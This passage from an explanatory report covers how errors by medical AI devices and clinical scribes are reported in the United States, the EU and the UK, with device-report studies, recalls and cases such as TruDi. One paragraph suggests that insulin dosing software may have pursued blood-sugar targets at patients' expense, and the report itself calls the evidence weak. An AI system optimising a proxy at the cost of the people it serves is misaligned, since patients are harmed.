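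Gonzalez and Newberger generally welcome lighter regulation of low-risk software, but they question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. Risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. The revision also makes such harm harder to detect, because companies that no longer need authorization for these tools no longer face enforcement if they fail to report injuries.

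### Where scribes and chatbots fall

An ambient scribe that only drafts notes is probably not a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it regards clinical documentation software as administrative support, though it remains unclear how many kinds of documentation tool this covers. Some scribes now do more than draft notes. If one suggests a diagnosis or a drug, that function looks like decision support and would have to meet the four criteria to avoid counting as a device. One product can have both device and non-device functions, so the reporting rule could cover an error in a scribe's suggested diagnosis but not an error in the note beside it.

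Whether a general chatbot counts as a device depends mainly on what the company sells it for. The FDA says, for example, that activity monitors are not devices if nobody intends or markets them for a medical purpose. By the same logic, a chatbot sold for writing and research would not become a device just because a doctor asks it about a dose. A chatbot sold to doctors for clinical questions could fall outside the definition if it met the four criteria, but the fourth may be hard to meet because a language model's stated reasons may not be the real basis for its answer.

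Chatbots for patients are more likely to count as medical devices. In March 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up review, to a generative AI application for patients from RecovryAI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The reporting rule mostly does not cover the two most common uses of AI in the American Medical Association's survey, which are summarizing research and documenting visits. A few specialties use the imaging software that the rule does cover.

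### Where the reports go

The FDA has published device reports since the 1990s in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace MAUDE and the agency's databases for drugs, vaccines, food and tobacco. The FDA said the old systems handled about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. It promised real-time reports on all its products by the end of May.

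Device reports seem not to have moved to AEMS by that date. In late July, the FDA was still telling users that MAUDE's data "will become available" in AEMS during 2026. The old search page, the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, was also still running and updated monthly. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), which lists news from the agency's device center, doesn't mention the switch in any entry from late May to November 25. That is weak evidence that the data hadn't moved, since the agency could have moved it without listing it there. AI reports could be in either system, so it makes sense to search both.

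The move to AEMS does not change who must report, and it does not add the missing data on how often the products are used. The FDA warns that AEMS contains duplicate and unverified reports, that a report doesn't prove the product caused the event, and that nobody can use the reports to estimate how often an event occurs.

### Proposals for monitoring AI in use

The FDA has been considering a more active approach. On September 30, 2025, it asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including those with generative AI, according to Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments closed that December. Congress separately ordered the agency to say what new legal powers, if any, it would need to monitor AI devices after hospitals start using them. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that some groups wanted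 the agency to have new powers, while others were content with its existing ones.

The FDA returned to the subject on August 18 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*, it contains 26 questions, including some about monitoring devices in use and some about AI agents. One idea in the FDA paper is to monitor riskier devices more closely. But the FDA says the paper is not even draft guidance and does not consider whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Comments closed on October 19.

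The FDA also asked, less prominently, for comments by August 13 on how software outside the definition of a device, such as administrative software, affects patient safety. This request may matter more for scribes. The agency will use the comments in a 2026 report on the risks and benefits of such software. The report could document the gap, but only Congress can change the definition.

The FDA may reduce its pre-sale checks on some AI. In September it published a notice on exempting certain radiology software from premarket notification, the review that most AI devices go through. An exemption would make the agency more dependent on injury reports, which would still be required, as they are for devices of every risk class.

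### Who must report the scribe's "daily"?

If the scribe that wrote "daily" instead of "weekly" only drafts notes, and the FDA treats it as administrative software, nobody has to report the error under Part 803, even if the patient dies. The colleague who found the error could still submit a MedWatch form, but the form is for products that the FDA regulates, and the agency might have no power to act on the report.

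If the product also recommended doses for emergencies, that function would probably be a device. If it recommended the wrong dose and the patient died, the hospital would have 10 work days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer. If the patient survived with a serious injury, the hospital would have to tell only the manufacturer, which would then have to tell the FDA. These requirements would apply even if the doctor had signed the note without reading it properly, because the rule includes user error.

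If the patient takes one extra dose and feels fine, the hospital does not have to report the error. A manufacturer that hears about the error must report it if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. That likelihood would be hard to deny for a drug that is toxic at seven times the intended amount, but easy to deny for a vitamin.

If the visit took place in a private group practice, the practice would have no duty to report to the FDA, even after a death. The manufacturer would have that duty, but someone would have to tell it what happened.

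## What have FDA device reports revealed about AI?

The FDA received at least 1,401 reports about products on its list of AI-enabled devices between 2021 and October 2025, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation published in February 2026. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the list by June. The FDA's files don't mark which reports concern AI, so researchers search them for names or authorization numbers from the list.

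A match only means that the product contains AI. People report faults in a mammography machine's moving arm, X-ray tube and power supply, as well as in any software that looks for tumours. Reuters found that at least 115 of the 1,401 reports, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

### The early reports were mostly about hardware

In a 2023 analysis cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, researchers read the free text of 266 reports filed between January 2015 and October 2021 and sorted the events by cause. In 82% of the events, the device had failed to capture usable data, usually for mechanical reasons such as a part breaking or a scan stopping halfway. Only 25 reports described an error by the algorithm. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Actual harm was described in 16% of the reports.

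People's mistakes in using the devices caused far fewer events than device faults did, but they were more likely to hurt someone. Ten of the 18 reports about use described harm, compared with 33 of the 248 about faults. Five of the 18 came from people who had a heart attack while their home heart monitor displayed "normal sinus rhythm". One of them put off going to hospital because of the reading. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error, since the monitor checks only the heart's rhythm and its instructions say that it can't detect a heart attack. But someone with chest pain may take "normal" to mean that their heart is all right.

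One report in that collection could describe an alignment-relevant failure. An anonymous reporter wrote that a hospital's insulin dosing software lowered blood sugar twice as fast as was usual at other hospitals, that several patients had deteriorated, and that one had died. If that is true, the software may have corrected patients' blood sugar at the expense of their health. The evidence is weak because the reporter described no specific event, the manufacturer could not confirm any, and the hospital might have chosen aggressive settings. The report is still unusual because the reporter compared one hospital's results with those of others.

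In 2024 Ratwani, the MedStar Health researcher, and three colleagues published a study in *npj Digital Medicine* that examined 429 reports to see whether AI could have contributed to each event. They judged that it might have in 108 cases (25%), but another 148 reports (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The share of events to which AI might have contributed is therefore between 25% and 60%. Narrowing that range would require more information from the hospitals and manufacturers.

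### Most of the reports concern a few products

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports from the same years, a tiny fraction of the device reports the FDA receives. Of these reports, 857 were for malfunctions, 84 for injuries and two for deaths.

Two products account for 63% of the reports. One is a laboratory instrument that identifies bacteria and other microbes by comparing a sample with a library of known profiles. Its 319 reports were mostly about naming the wrong microbe. The other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. Its 275 reports were mostly about incorrect readings. A misidentified microbe could lead a doctor to choose the wrong antibiotic, but Babic and colleagues could seldom tell from the reports how serious the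 mistake was or whether the AI caused it.

Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the AI reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure conflicts with their own table, where the four largest product categories contain 776 of the 943 reports, so four devices can account for at most 82%. The reports are certainly concentrated, but it's doubtful that they are more concentrated than reports about other devices.

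A product can have many reports without being dangerous. Some users of the glucose meter had made mistakes, such as using expired test strips, and Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers with the most reports may just be the most diligent. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a count by the consultancy Hardian Health, gives the example of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning program whose maker reported small problems to the FDA more than 90 times without any of them ending in a recall.

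Both deaths involved users of the glucose meter, and each time a spouse had phoned the company to say that the user had died. One death turned out to be unrelated to the meter. In the other, the husband mentioned many health complications, and nothing suggested that the meter was involved. So in 14 years of data, Babic and colleagues found no death that anyone had traced to a device's AI.

The reports also have many gaps, and more of them than reports about devices in general:

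| Information | Missing from AI device reports | Missing from all device reports |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The 73% may be too high, since the counts that Babic and colleagues give for that item, 610 of 943, come to 65%.)

Location matters for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Suppose the FDA receives ten reports that a detector missed a fracture. An investigator would start with the scanner or the patients if all ten came from one hospital, and with the model if they came from ten different hospitals. The public data don't allow anyone to tell these cases apart. Following up doesn't always help either. The maker of the glucose meter told the FDA that one user had refused to go through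 troubleshooting with its staff and that another never replied.

### A false negative and two missing alerts

HeartFlow sells software that uses a CT scan to calculate how well blood flows through the arteries of the heart. According to a report from January 2019, a patient's HeartFlow analysis came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the first result was wrong. Doctors sent the patient for urgent cardiac catheterization, in which they thread a thin tube into the heart's arteries. HeartFlow reported an injury, investigated, and concluded that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

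Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label because the device didn't cause the harm, and they treat the case as over-reporting. That seems too strict. The FDA's rule covers user error, and a false negative that delays treatment may well have contributed to a serious injury, so HeartFlow was probably right to report it. But the label can mislead researchers who count injuries, because the database has three main types of event (malfunction, injury and death) and no way to record that a person made the mistake. That information appears only in the narrative, where the company is judging its own product. Babic and colleagues would like independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. That would make the reports more reliable, but it would be hard to fit into the FDA's deadlines.

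The other case is WAVE, a platform that lets staff monitor patients' heart rhythms and alarms remotely. Its two reports both describe emergency alerts that never reached their intended recipients. No patient was seriously harmed, and both reports were classified as malfunctions. The glucose meter would rank far above WAVE by number of reports, with nearly 140 times as many. Yet a lost alarm could kill a patient within minutes, while many of the meter's reports resulted from user error.

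Babic and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet analyse the narratives in these reports on a large scale. That is much less of an obstacle now, since a current language model could sort a thousand short narratives in an afternoon, though it couldn't supply facts that the reporter left out.

### How a device can fail without an event to report

Babic and colleagues ask whether a device has malfunctioned if it estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. Nobody can tell from one patient, because even if the estimate is accurate, about 20% of patients who receive it should be healthy.

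Now suppose that the device gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. If the percentages were right, the expected number of ill patients would be

$100 \times 0.8 = 80$

with a standard deviation of

$\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$

The actual number is 50 below the expected one, or 12.5 standard deviations, which rules out chance and means the device is badly miscalibrated. But each of the 70 healthy patients, taken alone, is still an ordinary case of a prediction that didn't come true.

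None of the 70 would necessarily lead to a report. A doctor who trusted the 80% might order a scan and some blood tests, find nothing, and send the patient home relieved. The patient has lost an afternoon and perhaps some money, which does not come close to meeting the FDA's definition of a serious injury. If the product's labeling promises accurate percentages, the device has also malfunctioned in the legal sense, but the doctors and patients don't know that.

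Fewer than 100 patients would be enough to reveal an error this large. If the percentages were right, only about one in 1,200 groups of ten patients would include three or fewer who were ill. But the ten patients may have seen ten different doctors, and some of the diagnoses may have taken weeks. Someone has to collect the predictions and outcomes in one place, and the FDA's reporting rule doesn't require hospitals to do that.

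Babic and colleagues describe other problems that involve no malfunction in the ordinary sense. A diabetes model might give its result as log odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance and 1.4 means about 80%. A doctor who isn't used to the scale could easily take 1.4 for a low risk, even though the software worked perfectly. A triage tool might be so unhelpful that doctors ignore it, and few people would think of reporting that to the manufacturer. A skin cancer detector might rely on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and so misclassify harmless moles as malignant more often in pale patients. To notice this, someone has to compare two patients who differ in skin tone but are alike in every way that matters medically.

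The algorithm that health systems trained on cost belongs in this group, because a doctor could not have found an event to report by looking at any single score.

### The products with no reports at all

Hardian Health searched for reports and recalls involving AI software that isn't part of a machine. It lists ten product categories, covering 244 authorized devices, with no reports or recalls. These categories include tools that flag urgent scans, look for cancers and detect fractures. Babic and colleagues did find two reports in the category for urgent scans, one of them about an injury, though a count this low is still not reassuring.

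Some missed diagnoses are inevitable at the accuracy these products advertise. If a bleed detector read 50,000 head scans a year, 2% of the scans showed a bleed, and the detector caught 95% of those, it would miss 50 bleeds a year. A miss within the product's stated accuracy isn't a malfunction, and radiologists would catch many of the 50 missed bleeds, but some of the others would injure patients seriously enough to require a report. Hardian Health rejects the explanations that nobody uses the products or that they are completely safe, and concludes that manufacturers and users aren't reporting. The company does business in this field and runs its own database of devices, but its conclusion is hard to avoid.

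### What recalls add

The FDA calls any correction or removal of a product that breaks its rules a "recall". A software recall may therefore be only a repair, and hospitals often keep using the product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. The manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors, a kind of failure that device reports rarely describe clearly.

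Manufacturers started 43.4% of the recalls within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the same review, called 510(k). That review doesn't require a company to test its product on patients before selling it. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also have more customers to find the faults.

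Ren, Zheng and colleagues (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026) studied 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43. Their count is lower probably because they matched devices to recalls differently. They also checked MAUDE for reports on each device, and the websites of 18 European regulators for manufacturers' safety notices.

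Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 had no matching report in MAUDE, and 22 of those had no European notice either. The search may have missed some reports filed under other names, but manufacturers still seem to have found many of these faults without a published report from a hospital, perhaps through their own testing or complaints that never became reports. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite another analysis, which covered 691 devices and found no adverse event reports for 26 of 40 recalled devices. One product in that analysis could show a different patient's images when a doctor compared scans.

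The device reports gave some warning of recalls. Manufacturers recalled 14 of the 52 devices that had reports in MAUDE (27%) and 29 of the 851 that had none (3%). Problems with how people used a device seemed to be the most strongly linked to recall. A device with such a problem on record had about 3.3 times the hazard of recall, although the credible interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the true effect could be anywhere from none to very large. As in Lee's analysis, devices without clinical studies were recalled more often (7.8%) than devices with them (2.6%).

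Recalls are useful because the manufacturer has investigated the problem, named a cause and identified the affected units. But they happen only after the manufacturer has found the fault and decided to act publicly. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so their figures would not include a faulty model that a company fixed quietly. Recalls also tend to involve products with hardware. In Ren's study, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of stand-alone software.

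### The TruDi sinus surgery system

The best-known case from the FDA's reports is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system, which it had been selling for about three years. Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people over the four years to November 2025.

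Most of those injuries allegedly happened because TruDi showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Spinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed. One also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them, and both cases were ongoing in February.

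Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury.

Integra has a point about the reports. The FDA received eight in about three years and then at least 100 in about four, so the yearly average rose about ninefold. The reports don't include the number of operations, and if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would not have changed. The FDA also sometimes gets several reports of one incident. The same surgeon performed both operations that ended in strokes, which makes it harder to separate the device's role from whatever else the two cases had in common.

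The AI's role is also somewhat unclear. Acclarent said in a post that the software used machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the injury reports concern the position of instruments, which sounds like a different function. The AI may have misread the anatomy and made the position look wrong, the update that added the AI may have disturbed the tracking, or the tracking may always have failed occasionally and more people were now using it.

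None of this rules out a problem with the device. A ninefold rise after a major software change is a signal, meaning a pattern that suggests a new problem and should be investigated. To find the cause, an investigator would need the software's logs from each operation, the version installed and the number of operations before and after the change.

Reuters found two smaller examples of the same difficulty. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use AI to screen out false alarms, had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed, but declined to explain each case fully. Another report was a complaint that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, was labeling fetal structures as the wrong body parts.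 The person who filed it blamed the algorithm directly, which few do. The program's owner, Samsung Medison, answered that the report "does not indicate any safety issue", but outsiders cannot check either company's answer.

### Better fields or regular performance reports?

Researchers broadly agree that the present system doesn't work for AI, but they put different remedies first. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, would begin with the databases. They looked at those of 20 regulators around the world and found that most don't tag products as AI and that they keep adverse events, recalls and approvals apart. They want a standard vocabulary for AI, and identifiers that connect each version of a product to its reports and recalls. Regulators could later link their databases and analyse new reports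 almost as they arrive. (One of the contributing organizations is Hardian Health, so the two sources are not fully independent.)

Better fields on the report form would have helped with several of the cases above. A field for the software version and the AI functions in use would have made the TruDi reports far more informative, and a field for the part people played would have kept HeartFlow's false negative out of a count of software failures. But reporters leave many of the existing fields blank and might also skip new ones. New fields also wouldn't help with the device that outputs 80% a hundred times, because nobody would fill in the form.

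Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report on performance every three months if anything has changed. Manufacturers would have to disclose significant updates to the training data and substantial changes in where and on whom hospitals use the product. They would also compare results across groups of patients and check whether similar patients get similar answers. A more radical option is to replace reports of single events with labels, like those on food, showing which patients a model was trained and tested on. Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators would together keep these labels up to date. Hardian Health likewise wants the FDA to consider making periodic safety reports mandatory. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the company produces data confirming that the product works.

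Regular performance reports could expose the miscalibrated device, but only if the manufacturer knows which patients turned out to be ill. Often it won't, because the diagnosis is in the hospital's records. Babic and colleagues concede that a product's patients can change without its manufacturer finding out. The manufacturer would also be evaluating its own product, and averages could hide rare failures. If WAVE delivered 99.99% of its alerts in a quarter, its report would look excellent, but the two alerts that never arrived would still be worth investigating. Performance reports would therefore be better as an addition to reports of single events than as a replacement for them.

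FDA staff would also have to read the quarterly reports, which could number up to 6,456 a year for the 1,614 entries on the list. The FDA unit that specialized in testing medical AI had about 40 people in early 2025, and about 15 of them then lost their jobs or left during the Trump administration's cuts, current and former employees told Reuters. A health department spokesperson said the FDA was still recruiting people with expertise in digital health and AI.

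## What must be reported in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

Europe already has some of what Babic and colleagues want for the United States. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to write safety reports, at least once a year for higher-risk devices and every two years for medium-risk ones. Each report must give the device's sales, an estimate of the population using it and, where practicable, how often they use it. MAUDE has no such denominator, and European researchers rarely see one either because manufacturers don't have to publish these reports.

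The rules on single events are more complicated. In the EU, two laws overlap when a device contains AI. Britain has its own device regulator, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England runs a national database of safety events.

### Vigilance under the device rules

*Vigilance* is the EU's term for reporting and investigating harm from devices already on sale. The Medical Device Regulation defines an *incident* as a malfunction, a loss of performance, an undesirable side effect, an inadequacy in the manufacturer's information, or a user error caused by the device's ergonomics. This covers fewer user errors than the FDA's rule, but some of the others may still qualify if the manufacturer's information was inadequate. For example, a European regulator could ask whether the display and instructions were adequate for the home heart monitors that displayed "normal sinus rhythm" during heart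 attacks.

A *serious incident* is one that led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Incidents that "might have led" to harm include near misses. If a monitoring platform loses an alarm but a nurse happens to notice the patient in time, the manufacturer still has to report the lost alarm, normally within 15 days, which is half the time allowed in the United States.

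The 15 days start only when the manufacturer learns of the event, and EU law doesn't require hospitals or clinicians to tell the manufacturer. The regulation only requires governments to encourage them to report. Germany and France go further and require professional users to report suspected serious incidents to the national authority.

Manufacturers must also report trends, which matters more for AI. If minor incidents become significantly more frequent or severe, and the change could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks, the manufacturer must tell the authorities even if no single incident was serious. For example, if complaints about missed wrist fractures rise from 20 a month to 45 after an update, while the number of scans stays the same, the rise could require a report even if every fracture healed normally. But manufacturers can count only the complaints they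 receive, so the trend excludes fractures that a radiologist spots and adds to the report without complaining to the manufacturer.

### Article 73 of the AI Act

*Article 73* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The provider is usually the company that developed the system. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which is the case for most diagnostic software.

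Under the Act's own definition, a serious incident is a malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One of these outcomes must have occurred, so the lost alarm would not count.

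| Event | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Unexpected serious deterioration in health | 10 days | 15 days |
| Serious threat to public health | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Widespread infringement of people's rights, or disruption of critical infrastructure | Not covered as such | 2 days |

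For AI that is already a medical device, paragraph 10 of the article limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights. Manufacturers report deaths and injuries only through vigilance, so they don't have to report the same death under both laws.

The remaining duty to report under Article 73 is narrow, but it covers failures that vigilance handles badly. For example, a device that ranks patients for follow-up scans might place one ethnic group below equally ill patients from another. If no single ranking seriously injures anyone, there may never be a serious incident to report to the device authority. The pattern could still break EU law against discrimination, and Article 73 would then require a report. The American algorithm trained on cost had this kind of fault, and researchers found it only by comparing the groups.

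The Act also gives duties to *deployers*, meaning anyone who uses an AI system professionally. A hospital is a deployer, and so is a doctor in solo practice, whom the American rule would exempt. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider "immediately". In the European Commission's draft guidance, this means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Commission published the draft on September 26, 2025, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025). The Act's deadline for the finished guidance was almost two months earlier, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version.

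To protect evidence, Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The device rules contain a similar restriction. It is less clear that either rule would stop a routine update from replacing the faulty model before anyone at the company had connected that model with an incident.

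### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed separately in the Act's Annex III.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73. The Act's general start date is still August 2, 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum [FPF], 2026), and the article has formally applied since then. But Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rule that decides which systems are high-risk. The most likely reading is that no medical device manufacturer has to report under Article 73 until August 2028. The law firm Reed Smith gives the same date for medical devices to comply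 with the high-risk rules. The Omnibus also postponed the deployer's duty to inform the provider.

The high-risk rules will apply to a system on sale before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some devices may remain exempt for longer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but the Omnibus doesn't specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority. For now, a clinician in the EU who finds a dangerous error in an AI device should report it through the vigilance system, which has covered such devices under the current regulation since 2021.

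### A revision that could remove Article 73 for devices

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that could end the AI Act's reporting duty for devices before the duty takes practical effect. The proposal would move medical devices to the part of the Act's product list where the Omnibus has already put machinery. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products there, and Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is not one of them. According to a position paper by the German Medical Association (2026), AI devices would no longer be subject to most of the Act, including the duties of deployers. The association accepts the proposal's aim but has doubts about the approach.

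The Omnibus requires the Commission to write the relevant parts of Article 73 into the machinery rules by August 2028. The device proposal only allows the Commission to amend the safety and performance requirements for devices. Unless lawmakers add a provision, the specific duty to report discrimination by a medical device could disappear.

The proposal would also relax vigilance. Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that don't involve a death, a serious deterioration in health or a public health threat. Under the regulation's definition of a serious incident, these are mainly near misses, events that might have caused such harm. Manufacturers would update their periodic safety reports less often, and some software would move to a lower risk class. The Commission estimates that its simplifications would together save more than €3 billion a year.

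None of this is law yet. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, says that several governments support limiting how the AI Act applies to devices. Governments also broadly support the changes to surveillance, though several see gaps and worry about the cumulative effect. In June, Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) has since reported that a vote will take place in December. Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a text afterwards.

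### Yellow Card and the British device rules

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. Manufacturers must report incidents to it through an online portal called MORE, and stronger surveillance rules have applied in Great Britain since June 16, 2025, according to the MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)*. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's device rules.

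Clinicians and patients use the Yellow Card scheme, which began with reports of medicines' side effects and now has a form for software and AI. The scheme defines an adverse incident as an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. Its examples include false negatives and poor calibration. In guidance that the AI Standards Hub lists as *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents*, the MHRA also tells manufacturers that software is most likely to cause indirect harm, such as a delayed diagnosis. A clinician could reasonably report a missed bleed without first deciding whether the software or the radiologist was to blame.

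NHS organizations should report safety concerns about devices, but the MHRA describes this as best practice and "not legally required". The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, expects them as a professional duty to report device incidents that put patients at risk or could do so. According to guidance from the British Society of Interventional Radiology, small incidents matter because they may be more significant when combined with similar reports.

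Other Yellow Card advice fits software less well. In its guidance *The Yellow Card scheme*, the MHRA asks people not to throw away or repair a device after an incident. A hospital can't set aside a model that runs on the vendor's servers as it could a faulty pump. The nearest equivalent would be to save the output and note the time and version.

### LFPSE and the clinical safety standards

NHS England's Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE) is the national database of patient safety incidents in NHS care in England. Hospitals' incident reporting systems send reports to it, so a nurse who fills in the local form is usually also reporting nationally. GPs can use a web form. LFPSE accepts reports of adverse events, near misses and hazards, whether or not the software involved is legally a medical device.

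England also has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that use it. Each organization must have a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in risk management, and keep a *hazard log* listing the ways the software could harm patients and the safeguards against each. It must also record safety incidents and reconsider the hazards in response. The MHRA has stressed that registering software as a device does not replace this local assessment, according to the trade association techUK.

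For the scribe that wrote "daily" instead of "weekly", a practice's hazard log might list "wrong dose in note" as the hazard and the doctor's check before signing as the safeguard. The colleague's discovery shows that the check failed, so the safety officer should ask whether it is good enough. Reviewing the safeguard is better than only correcting the note, but it depends on the colleague telling the officer. The log also stays with the practice, so following the standard does not by itself alert other practices that use the same scribe.

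### What British guidance asks of scribe users

British guidance treats scribes more strictly than the FDA seems to. NHS England says that a product that only transcribes speech, in a form users can easily check, is probably not a medical device, while one that uses generative AI to summarize probably is. Most ambient scribes write a summary, so a product that the FDA would probably treat as administrative software could be a medical device in an English clinic, in which case its manufacturer would have to report serious incidents.

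The MHRA has urged GPs to use only AI scribes registered as medical devices and to report all suspected inaccuracies, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* (about August 2025). NHS England told NHS organizations in June 2025 that any scribe they use must meet its standards. Practices were also advised to appoint a clinical safety officer with two days' training, but there was some confusion about the guidance.

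A GP who commented on the article thought the MHRA's request odd, because doctors don't report mistakes that they notice and fix in their own first drafts. The comparison is fair for an isolated slip, but a scribe may make the same error in thousands of clinics. Reporting *every* inaccuracy would still be a lot to ask. At the roughly three errors per draft that Biro's team found, a GP who sees 30 patients a day would have about 90 to report daily. A request for only dangerous or recurring errors would be easier to follow.

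### How many reports mention AI?

The only published figure for these systems seems to come from the MHRA, which told Pulse that a search of the Yellow Card database had found no adverse incident reports related to AI scribes. Given the results of the tests of scribes, there were very probably errors to report. Clinicians may have corrected them without telling anyone, thought that the scheme covered only medicines, or sent reports that the search missed because they didn't mention AI. The search also covered only scribes and is more than a year old.

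No one appears to have counted or analysed AI-related events from LFPSE or vigilance reports from across the EU. Ren's team searched European regulators' websites, but only for manufacturers' safety notices. Researchers therefore have almost nothing to analyse in Europe, unlike in the United States, where they can at least debate what the reports mean.

### Comparison with the United States

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
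|---|---|---|---|
| Must clinicians report? | No, but hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries | Not under the device rules, though some countries require it; deployers must inform providers once the AI Act's postponed rules apply | No legal duty under Yellow Card; doctors have a professional one |
| Do near misses count? | Only for manufacturers, if a malfunction could kill or seriously injure someone when repeated | Yes under vigilance, for manufacturers; no under Article 73 | Yes, in both Yellow Card and LFPSE |
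| Does any of this cover software that isn't a device? | Not the FDA's mandatory rule | Only high-risk uses under the AI Act | Yes, through LFPSE and the clinical safety standards in England |

EU law covers little software that isn't a medical device. Annex III of the AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, so Article 73 could apply to these, in practice from December 2027. Drafting clinical notes is not on the list. If a scribe's manufacturer sells it only for documentation, and it falls outside the device definition, neither EU law requires anyone to report that it wrote "daily" instead of "weekly", even if the patient dies. In England, the colleague could record the same error in LFPSE without finding out what kind of product the scribe is.

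## How do hospitals and patient safety organizations record AI errors?

England's Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) service collects reports from across the NHS in one database, whatever software was involved. The United States has no equivalent. An American clinician's report starts in the hospital's own system and may then go to a state agency, a patient safety organization (PSO) or a non-profit investigator. Each has its own rules about who it can share reports with. They can't learn much about AI errors unless someone recorded that AI was involved.

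### Flags at MedStar and Duke

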